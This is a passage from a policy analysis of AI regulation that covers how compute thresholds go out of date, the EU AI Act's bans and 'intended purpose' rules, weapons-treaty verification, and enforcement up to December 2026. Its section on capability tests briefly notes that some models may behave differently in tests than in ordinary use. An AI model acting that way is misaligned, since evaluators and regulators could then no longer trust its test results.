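If a capability needs *C* FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it needs *C* / *r*^*t*. The table starts from a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP, the legal threshold in California and New York.

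| Yearly fall | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, in about two years a developer could match a model trained at California's compute threshold while using only enough compute to reach the EU's. At the middle rate, the developer could match it in two years with compute well below both thresholds.

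These rates are rough. Epoch AI calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", because companies often keep their training compute secret and developers can tune models to do well on tests. The estimates also cover little of the training after the first stage, which has produced much of the recent progress. Still, a compute threshold has to treat OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, the same as its GPT-3 from 2020, because both used the same amount of training compute, even though the newer model does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge.

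Some evidence also suggests that thresholds may last longer than the table indicates. In an experiment that Epoch AI describes, a modern network design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one at a scale of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If improvements generally help most at large scale, a small group with few chips gains less from them than a big company does. The experiment used tiny models by today's standards, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends.

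The compute needed for a fixed capability is falling, but the compute that leading developers use is rising about 5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Whether a regulator should raise or lower a compute threshold therefore depends on the threshold's purpose, and a legislature that never decided on that purpose will have trouble updating the threshold even with good data. A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models, which is roughly how the EU describes high-impact capabilities, should rise 5-fold a year, from 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26 after two years. One meant to catch any model that could help an amateur make a weapon should fall 10-fold a year, reaching 10^23 over the same period, which is 2,500 times lower.

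### Distillation and computing at the time of use

Distillation is one reason training compute falls. A developer puts many questions to a large model, records the answers, and trains a smaller model to reproduce them. The smaller model needs much less compute to learn from these answers than to learn the same things from raw text. Epoch AI cites an early language model called DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute. Today's models may not compress as well, but at that ratio, a distilled copy of a 10^26 FLOP model would need only 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the EU's threshold.

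It doesn't help much to count the teacher's work as well. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples writes a trillion tokens of answers, and a developer trains a 20-billion-parameter model on all of them:

- writing the answers: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP
- training the smaller model: 6 × (2 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The total is 9.2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. A law could also count the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher model, but then every model that learned from it would exceed the threshold, including one that had only learned to sort customers' emails.

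Small copies also spread easily. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. A model with 30 billion parameters, roughly what such a card can hold in compressed form, would need 56 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, almost four times as many as the 400-billion-parameter model used. A duty that applies to the developer who first releases a dangerous ability may therefore not apply to people who release the same ability a year later in a model that runs on a home computer.

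Users can also get more out of a trained model by letting it work on a question for longer or attempt it repeatedly. None of this counts towards a training threshold. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt, and the user can tell when an answer is right. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent.

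Models that reason at length before answering first appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI's dashboard shows the best score on its capabilities index rising by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Extra computing at the time of use explains only part of the faster rise, because developers also train models to reason, and that training counts toward thresholds based on training compute.

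This route has a recurring cost that distillation avoids, because a developer pays for training once but a user pays for the extra attempts every time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts this but predicts that the burden will shrink, because the price of reaching a given capability is falling so fast. A legislature could try to set a second threshold for computing at the time of use, but it would then have to monitor customers as well as developers. That would be much more intrusive and would lose the simplicity that made compute an attractive measure.

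### Two American rules that did not last

Politicians can also abolish a threshold long before it is technically out of date. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on the training and testing of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, presumably because such models can be dangerous at a much smaller size. The order let the Commerce Department revise these numbers as the technology changed, but the department made little progress on this before President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

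The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion lasted even less time. The Commerce Department issued it on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. As Gupta and Reddie describe it, the framework gave trusted allies easier access to advanced chips, barred their export to countries of concern, and set quotas for everyone else. It also controlled exports of model weights, mainly based on how much compute was used to train the model. The new administration announced in May that it would withdraw the framework, days before companies had to start complying. In December 2025 it allowed sales of powerful Nvidia chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue.

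Gupta and Reddie argue that if the framework had specified the harm it was meant to prevent, officials would have needed evidence about that harm before reversing the framework. A purpose definition would have specified the harm at least partly.

A different definition probably wouldn't have saved Biden's executive order on AI. A president can revoke a predecessor's order whatever it contains, and Trump's revocation also removed sections on privacy and civil rights that were unrelated to compute. Compute thresholds enacted by legislatures have lasted better so far. California's is still in force, and the EU kept its threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations when it reopened the AI Act in 2026. A purpose-based law has lasted too. In 1990 Congress made it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, with an exception for peaceful purposes, and the law has remained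 in force under every president since. All of these are statutes, so their survival is better evidence that executive orders are easy to undo than that one kind of definition outlasts the other.

A purpose definition is politically harder to repeal than a capability threshold. To repeal a ban on using AI to build weapons, a politician has to defend letting people do it, whereas raising a threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 looks like a technical adjustment. But a purpose ban is also easier to keep because it requires little of honest companies. It would not have made any of them send the government their test results, which was the main reason for Biden's thresholds.

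### Why Article 5 needed amending

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the amendment that added sexual images to Article 5 followed on 27 July 2026. In the recitals, the European Union attributes the change to "technological and societal developments" since it adopted the Act. None of the original eight prohibitions contains a compute figure or names a particular model, so avoiding technical measures was not enough to prevent the need for an amendment within two years.

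A law can go out of date because the technology it describes changes, or because it doesn't name a harm that people come to care about. The Schedules went out of date because of technology. Poisoning was the same harm in 2018 as in 1997, but the molecule used in 2018 wasn't on the list. Compute thresholds go out of date in the same way, as developers find ways to get the same abilities with less compute.

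Article 5 went out of date mostly because it did not cover AI-generated sexual images. Its ban on manipulation still works for products that few people had in mind when the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, such as companion chatbots. Tools for making sexual images already existed by then. In 2019, an app called DeepNude was turning photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. By 2026 far more people were using such tools, and legislators had seen what happened when a large social network offered one.

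The chemical treaty avoids this problem partly because it forbids toxic chemicals by default and lists only what it permits. Its narrow subject also helps, because new poisons don't usually cause new kinds of injury. But the treaty leaves out chemicals that damage only crops, so a state that destroyed a neighbour's harvest with a new weedkiller would not be using a chemical weapon under the treaty's definition.

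AI can affect people in many more ways than a poison can, so a closed list of harmful uses will probably keep needing additions. The EU could have written a general ban on AI practices that seriously harm people's dignity or safety. That ban would not have needed amending in 2026, but companies facing fines of 7 per cent of turnover would have had a much stronger complaint about vagueness than they have now.

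Changes in technology could also make parts of Article 5 out of date. Point (e), on facial recognition databases, applies only to untargeted scraping. A company that bought photos of the same faces in bulk from a photo-sharing app could build much the same database without scraping anything, although data protection law might stop it. The 2026 amendment is more carefully worded. The words "or similar material" in its ban on intimate images should extend the ban to a virtual-reality scene without another amendment.

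### Who can update each definition, and how quickly

| Definition | Who can change it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical treaty's Schedules | The Executive Council, or the full Conference if a member state objects | About nine months after the Council's decision if nobody objects; almost 20 months from the formal proposal for the Novichoks |
| Chemical treaty's definition of a weapon | A special conference at which one vote against is enough to block the change, followed by ratification | No state has ever secured a change |
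| Prohibitions in the AI Act | The European Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Under ten months from the Spanish and French request to the date the new ban applied |
| The AI Act's compute threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | An objection period of three months, which they can extend by another three |
| California's compute threshold | The state legislature, with yearly advice from a state department from 2027 | As long as a new law takes |
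| A US executive order | The president | A day |

The Chemical Weapons Convention's amendment procedure would be too slow for a compute threshold. If the training compute needed for a given ability falls 10-fold a year, it drops by a factor of 1.8 during the Commission's three-month objection period, and by a factor of 178 over the 27 months between the Salisbury attack and the new Schedules. If it falls 3-fold a year, the drop over those 27 months is still a factor of about 12. The treaty drafted by MIRI's researchers, which sets a cap of 10^24 FLOP, could work only if some body could lower the cap far more quickly than states amended the Schedules.

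A quick procedure also makes it easy to weaken a rule. Officials who can lower a threshold in three months can raise it as quickly, perhaps after lobbying by the companies it covers. The states that wanted Novichoks added to the Schedules had to wait more than two years, but a state that wanted sarin removed would have to follow the same procedure, and almost every other member would object.

The EU's compute threshold is easier to change than its prohibitions. Under the EU's constitutional rules, legislators can let the Commission amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law. A threshold that determines who has to run tests and file reports can count as non-essential, but Parliament and the Council must decide which conduct to forbid under threat of fines in the hundreds of millions. The Commission's yearly review of Article 5 can therefore lead only to a proposal. Because a prohibition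 takes longer to fix than a threshold, its drafters have more reason to name the harm and leave out the technique.

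## Whose purpose counts, and how it can be proved

A ban that depends on purpose has to settle whose purpose matters. The weapons treaties bind states, and each state must pass criminal laws for the people under its control. A drum of chlorine tends to have one holder at a time, so an inspector knows whom to question. An AI system has several holders, and each may have a different purpose for it. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, sorts them into companies that train the underlying model, those that adapt it, those that build it into products, and those that use the products.

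Suppose a developer trains a language model and sells access to it for any lawful use. A software firm builds the model into a tool for writing office documents. A retailer buys the tool for its staff, and one manager uses it to rank job applicants, telling it to put anyone who might soon take maternity leave at the bottom. Only the manager wants to discriminate. If the law considers only the developer's purpose, nobody has broken it. But if every user's purpose counts against everyone further up the chain, this manager's use could make the language model illegal.

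The AI Act avoids both results by giving providers and deployers separate duties, so a deployer can breach its bans even if the provider does not. *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that "use" in Article 5 includes misuse, foreseeable or not. The retailer therefore can't defend itself by arguing that the software firm never imagined what the retailer's manager did.

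### The provider describes its own purpose

Most of the argument about purpose in the AI Act concerns high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers of these systems will have heavy duties from December 2027. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, as described in the provider's documents. The provider therefore writes much of the evidence on whether the duties apply to it, and it can save a lot of money by describing its product narrowly.

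CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* reports that some providers of general-purpose systems had begun to forbid high-risk uses in their licence terms. It quotes Dessislava Savova, a lawyer at Clifford Chance, who thought a provider could argue that failing to prevent a use is different from designing a system for it. The opposite view is that a provider that allows a high-risk use in its policy has accepted it as one of the system's functions.

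A narrow description can be honest. If the software firm has never tested its writing tool on job applications, it should tell customers not to use it for that. But the same warning would protect a firm that privately expects half its sales to come from recruiters.

The AI Act took the idea of intended purpose from EU product law, which gives a lot of weight to the maker's account of what a product is for. In *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), the Court of Justice considered a device that records electrical activity in the brain. Its maker had said it was not for diagnosis or treatment. The court decided that such a device counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, even though doctors could obviously use it.

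The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, would give providers less control over what counts as a system's intended purpose. If a provider presents its system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote it. If the software firm forbids recruitment in its terms but its advertisement shows a manager with a stack of CVs, its system would be high-risk.

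DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that it may set a high bar for providers. It also makes the test partly about capability, because when a provider says nothing about a use, the Commission would infer the purpose partly from what the system can do. That seems a sensible way to deal with providers who stay silent strategically, but it fits poorly with the Act's wording, which refers to the use that the provider intends and has specified. The guidelines won't bind the courts, and a provider could cite *Brain Products* against them.

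### When someone downstream changes the purpose

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who later makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. The original provider stops being the provider of that particular system but must help the new one. Since the 2026 amendment, that help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing.

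The original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An exclusion can therefore both keep the company out of the high-risk rules and free it from helping customers who ignore the exclusion. Those customers would have to prove that a system is safe without the information they need.

In the example, the retailer might become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system because of what one manager did. A provider that neglects its duties for a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry, quoted by CEE Legal Matters, called these provisions a potential "massive time bomb", since a company could become a provider without its directors knowing. The Act doesn't clearly settle whether one employee's unauthorised use is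 enough to make the company a provider. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

When someone modifies a general-purpose model, rather than a system built from one, the EU uses training compute instead of purpose to decide whether they become the provider of a new model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the threshold is one third of the original training compute. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so its threshold is 1.2 × 10^25. Retraining it on 100 million tokens of weapons manuals would take 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the original compute. Whoever did this would not become the provider of a new model, even though they had completely changed what the model was for.

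*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, adds that intended purpose can be harder to discern in general-purpose systems and in "agentic" systems, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps. If the retailer asks an agent to fill a vacancy, the agent may rank the applicants without being told to, in which case no person has chosen the high-risk use. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse partly covers this, because it includes behaviour that results from a system's interaction with other AI systems. A rule about what providers should foresee can cover an agent's unexpected action more easily than a rule about what someone intended.

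### Inferring intent from outward facts

Companies rarely write down that they mean to break the law, so courts infer intent from conduct. American courts have long done this in cases about products with both lawful and unlawful uses.

In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a drug wholesaler's conviction for conspiracy after it sold morphine by post to a doctor in a small South Carolina town. The doctor bought at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month, although officials had warned the company that an average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. By weight, he was buying at least 300 times that amount. The Court held that a jury could infer from such sales, continued after the warning, that the company meant to help him sell the drug illegally.

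*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned free file-sharing software that people mostly used to copy music and films illegally. The Supreme Court found strong evidence that the distributors intended the illegal copying. They had courted former users of Napster, a service notorious for it, and had not tried to develop filters, and their advertising income grew with use of the software. But the court added that the lack of a filter would not by itself make a distributor liable if the product had substantial lawful uses. The EU's 2026 ban on undressing software goes further, since missing safeguards can put a provider in breach without any evidence of a bad purpose.

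Concealment also matters, including when people hide facts from themselves. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patent problems without mentioning the copying. The Supreme Court treated this as equivalent to knowing about the patent. Its test requires that a defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

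A regulator could look for the same kinds of evidence about the "fashion editor" that is really an undressing app.

| Evidence | What would suggest an abusive purpose | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | The company buys advertisements on searches for "undress" | An outside agency chose the search terms |
| Design | One button removes all clothing | Customers use it to try on swimwear |
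| Training data | Thousands of matched clothed and nude photographs | The company is training a filter to recognise nudity |
| Quantities | 95 per cent of the pictures are nudes, though the company says it serves clothing shops | A few heavy users account for most of them |
| Concealment | The company tells its bank that it sells photo storage | Embarrassment about a lawful adult product |
| Conduct after a warning | The company keeps the feature and raises its price | It is still investigating the complaint |

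None of these six facts proves much alone, but together they would be hard to explain away because the company would need a separate excuse for each. Conduct after a warning is probably the most useful, because a regulator can create that evidence itself by sending the warning and watching what the company does.

This method is good at showing that a company had a bad aim, but it can't easily show that the company had no other aim, which Texas's "sole intent" wording requires.

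### An AI counterpart to "types and quantities"

The chemical treaty's "types and quantities" test lets an inspector check a stated purpose against the chemicals held, without having to establish anyone's intent. Quantity means little for software, because one copy of a model can serve a laboratory or a criminal market, and anyone with one copy can make a thousand. An AI law would have to check the stated purpose against something other than quantity.

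Training data can be evidence of a tool's purpose. A company that claims to sell a photo-editing tool for fashion has little need for matched clothed and nude photographs. This test works well for narrow tools whose legitimate versions need different data. It fails for drug discovery, because a legitimate company needs toxicity data to avoid making poisonous medicines. The model that Urbina and colleagues used had the right data for its stated purpose, yet it proposed poisons when they changed what it was searching for. The test would also reveal little about a general-purpose model trained on a large part of the internet, because hardly any kind of text would look out of place in its data.

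Who has access to a model can also be evidence of its purpose. A few dozen identified chemists might need a poison-designing model to develop antidotes. If a laboratory claims that purpose but offers the model to anonymous customers who pay in cryptocurrency, the access doesn't fit the claim. A company would find this evidence expensive to fake, because restricting access means turning customers away. The test is of little use for image editors, which have millions of legitimate users, and it can't show what a person plans to do with a model that runs only on their own computer.

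Patterns of use are the closest equivalent to counting cylinders. Suppose a chemical design service has 20,000 customers, 5 of whom are planning an attack, and its monitoring of requests flags 4 of those 5 and 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 200 honest customers along with the 4 attackers, so only about 2 per cent of those flagged would be planning an attack. That would justify asking all of them for an explanation, but not cutting them off, much less prosecuting them. An attacker could also spread requests over several accounts, and many honest companies would object to anyone reading their unpublished designs.

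Access looks like the best of these kinds of evidence for systems that could help someone kill large numbers of people, because such systems have few legitimate users and the law can require proof of who they are. For undressing apps, data and patterns of use are better evidence. A drafter could combine all three by permitting a dangerous system only "as long as its training data, safeguards and users are consistent with" a peaceful purpose. As in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the holder would have to show that the facts are consistent with the claimed purpose.

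### Inspection under the weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention defines its ban by purpose but has almost no means of checking compliance. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, a set of case studies meant to inform AI agreements, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) point out that the treaty has no formal inspection process. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining, much of it inside an organisation that presented itself as a civilian drug company. The programme came to light through defectors rather than the treaty's own procedures.

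Even a deadly accident didn't settle the matter. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Matthew Meselson, who later co-founded the Harvard Sussex Program, at first found that plausible. He couldn't lead a team there until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The team mapped where the victims had been and traced the outbreak to a plume from a military site.

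Member states spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would put confidential information at risk. Wasil and colleagues emphasise the concern about proprietary information. That concern would be at least as serious for AI, because the training data and weights that might reveal a system's purpose are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

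Inspectors can check purpose in biology when they have enough power. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors very broad rights in Iraq. They learned that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq claimed the medium was for hospital tests, but its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the imports would have lasted almost two centuries. Confronted with this kind of evidence, Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. This was the "types and quantities" test in practice, and it depended on import records and on access that few undefeated countries would grant.

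Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention compare a declared plant with its government's declaration. This gives inspectors a baseline, which is most of what a purpose test needs. The treaty provides challenge inspections for suspicions about any other site. The government to be inspected has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council can stop the inspection, by voting within 12 hours.

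The accuser takes a political risk because inspectors may find nothing, which may help explain why states left this power unused for so long. The inspected government has some time to clean up, since it can delay access beyond the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country. It can also protect secrets by covering equipment and logging off computers. Logging off computers is a reasonable concession at a chemical plant, but it would defeat the purpose of an inspection at an AI company.

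In Syria, where the government was hiding things, inspectors could confirm the destruction of the chemicals it declared but could not establish that it had declared them all. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, which other countries helped destroy under inspectors' oversight. OPCW staff spent the following years questioning gaps in the declaration, while further chemical attacks took place. The other members eventually suspended some of Syria's rights under the treaty.

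In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) conclude from many historical cases that arms control requires clear lines and some way to verify compliance, which can include ordinary intelligence work. They cite "no gas" as a simple rule that armies could understand. A rule based on purpose is that clear once someone has released the gas, but much less clear while a chemist is still choosing molecules, when a government would most like to intervene.

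Even when a rule sets a clear numerical limit, checking compliance requires access. New START limited American and Russian nuclear warheads to an agreed number. After Russia stopped inspections in 2022, both countries promised to stay under the limit, but neither could fully confirm that the other had done so.

### Inspecting chips, data centres and training records

A compute limit gives inspectors physical things to count. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, averages 40 per cent of that rate during training, and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. It performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. The table shows what a 90-day training run would need.

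| Training compute | Chips | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (cap in the treaty drafted by MIRI's researchers) | About 320 | 0.45 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | About 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10^26 FLOP (California and New York) | About 32,000 | 45 megawatts |

A 45-megawatt site is hard to hide from an electricity company, and 32,000 advanced chips can be traced through sales records. But 320 chips would fit in part of an ordinary office building. The lower a law sets its limit, the more it has to rely on tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than on inspectors seeing the building.

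An inspector can use a site's chips and electricity to work out the most computing it could have done, but not what the computing was for. The same machines can train a model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. The owner would therefore have to account for the chips' time, and small gaps matter. If the owner of 32,000 chips can't explain how it used 10 per cent of their capacity over 90 days, the unexplained computing is enough to train a model at the EU's threshold.

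Training records can help fill the gap. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of a model's weights and that developers keep a record of how they trained it. An inspector could pick a stretch between two snapshots, repeat the training and check whether it produces the same result. Suppose a developer divides its record into 10,000 stretches and falsifies 5 per cent of them. An inspector who repeats 60 at random has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of choosing at least one false stretch. The check would take only 0.6 per cent of the original compute.

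This would be strong evidence about a run the developer has declared, but it couldn't reveal an undeclared run on other chips. The inspector would also need to see the weights and at least part of the training data, which raises the American objection of 2001 again. But the training data would also give the inspector some evidence of purpose, which the number of chips doesn't provide.

Finished models are much harder to track than the machines that make them. Under the first START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could stay permanently outside certain missile factories and check every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. But the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model, at two bytes each, take up only 800 gigabytes, which fits on a drive that an employee could carry out in a pocket.

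### What capability tests can establish

A capability test can prove that a model is able to do something, such as design a working attack on a bank's computers, by having the model do it in front of an examiner. A failed test is far weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because a different prompt, an extra tool or a little retraining might have produced a success.

A test can only put an upper limit on how often a model does something. If an examiner makes 3,000 independent attempts to get forbidden instructions out of a model and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If users made a million similar attempts in a year, up to 1,000 could succeed. Some models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

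A test result also applies only to the version tested. A company may update its product every few weeks, and anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. A law that relies on tests would have to require retesting after significant changes, and someone would have to decide which changes are significant.

Capability tests cannot reveal purpose, because a defence laboratory and a terrorist group with identical copies of a model will get identical scores. Tests therefore suit duties that apply to everyone who holds a dangerous model, while a purpose ban needs evidence about data, users and conduct. Compute records are easier to check than capability tests or evidence of purpose, but they are the least informative about harm. Evidence of purpose is the most informative, but much of it appears only after people start using the system.

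### The enforcement record to December 2026

By early December 2026, the original bans in Article 5 had applied for 22 months, and there appears to be no published fine or court ruling under any of them. The courts have therefore not tested the Commission's broad reading of "purposefully manipulative" or any other view of what the bans require someone to prove.

By 5 December, the new ban on undressing software had applied for only three days. On the day it took effect, the European Commission sent its first information requests about such apps to app stores, Google Search and Meta, relying on the Digital Services Act rather than the ban. The Commission asked whether these companies had properly assessed the risk that their services fuel gender-based violence, and what they do to stop users, including children, from downloading illegal apps. It can ask an app store these questions without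 proving what an app's maker intended.

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office will enforce the ban. People can complain to them or go directly to court, which the Texas Act doesn't allow.

On 3 December, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is far too short to judge the ban, but the figure suggests that proving purpose won't always be the obstacle, since the purpose of a site that offers to undress people is obvious. Regulators may have more trouble identifying the owners and collecting fines from them, especially if they are outside Europe.

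Texas has a similar record. *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (Driscoll, 2026) reported in June that the state had sued nobody and collected no penalties under its AI Act, and no case appears to have followed by early December. After a complaint, however, the attorney general can demand a company's account of a system's purpose, training data, inputs and outputs, performance, known limitations and safeguards. The law firm Davis Polk describes what companies must supply as "high-level" information, so the attorney general may receive a summary of the training data rather than the data itself. The first evidence of a system's purpose would also be the company's own description.

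The attorney general's office has mostly relied on older law. In 2024 it used the state's law against deceptive trade practices to reach a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a healthcare AI company, over the company's claims about its products' accuracy. Driscoll points out that a violation of this law is easier to prove than the intent required by the AI Act. The state can show that an advertisement was misleading by comparing it with how the product performs.

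The state's largest AI case so far shows the same preference. In October 2026, Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports allegations that ChatGPT had encouraged vulnerable people into suicide and helped mass shooters. The Texas AI Act's ban on manipulation covers encouraging self-harm and crime, but only if a company intends it. Paxton instead accused OpenAI of breaching consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. He asked the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to make OpenAI get approval for new models from a court-appointed evaluator, a requirement that isn't in the Texas AI Act.

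The lack of cases under the Texas AI Act is only weak evidence that intent is too hard to prove, because one elected official, Attorney General Ken Paxton, decides whether to bring them. When Paxton sued OpenAI, he was running for the US Senate with heavy financial support from Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI. Klibanoff notes that Texas had taken no action over sexual deepfakes that people made with Musk's chatbot, Grok, while California's attorney general had opened an investigation.
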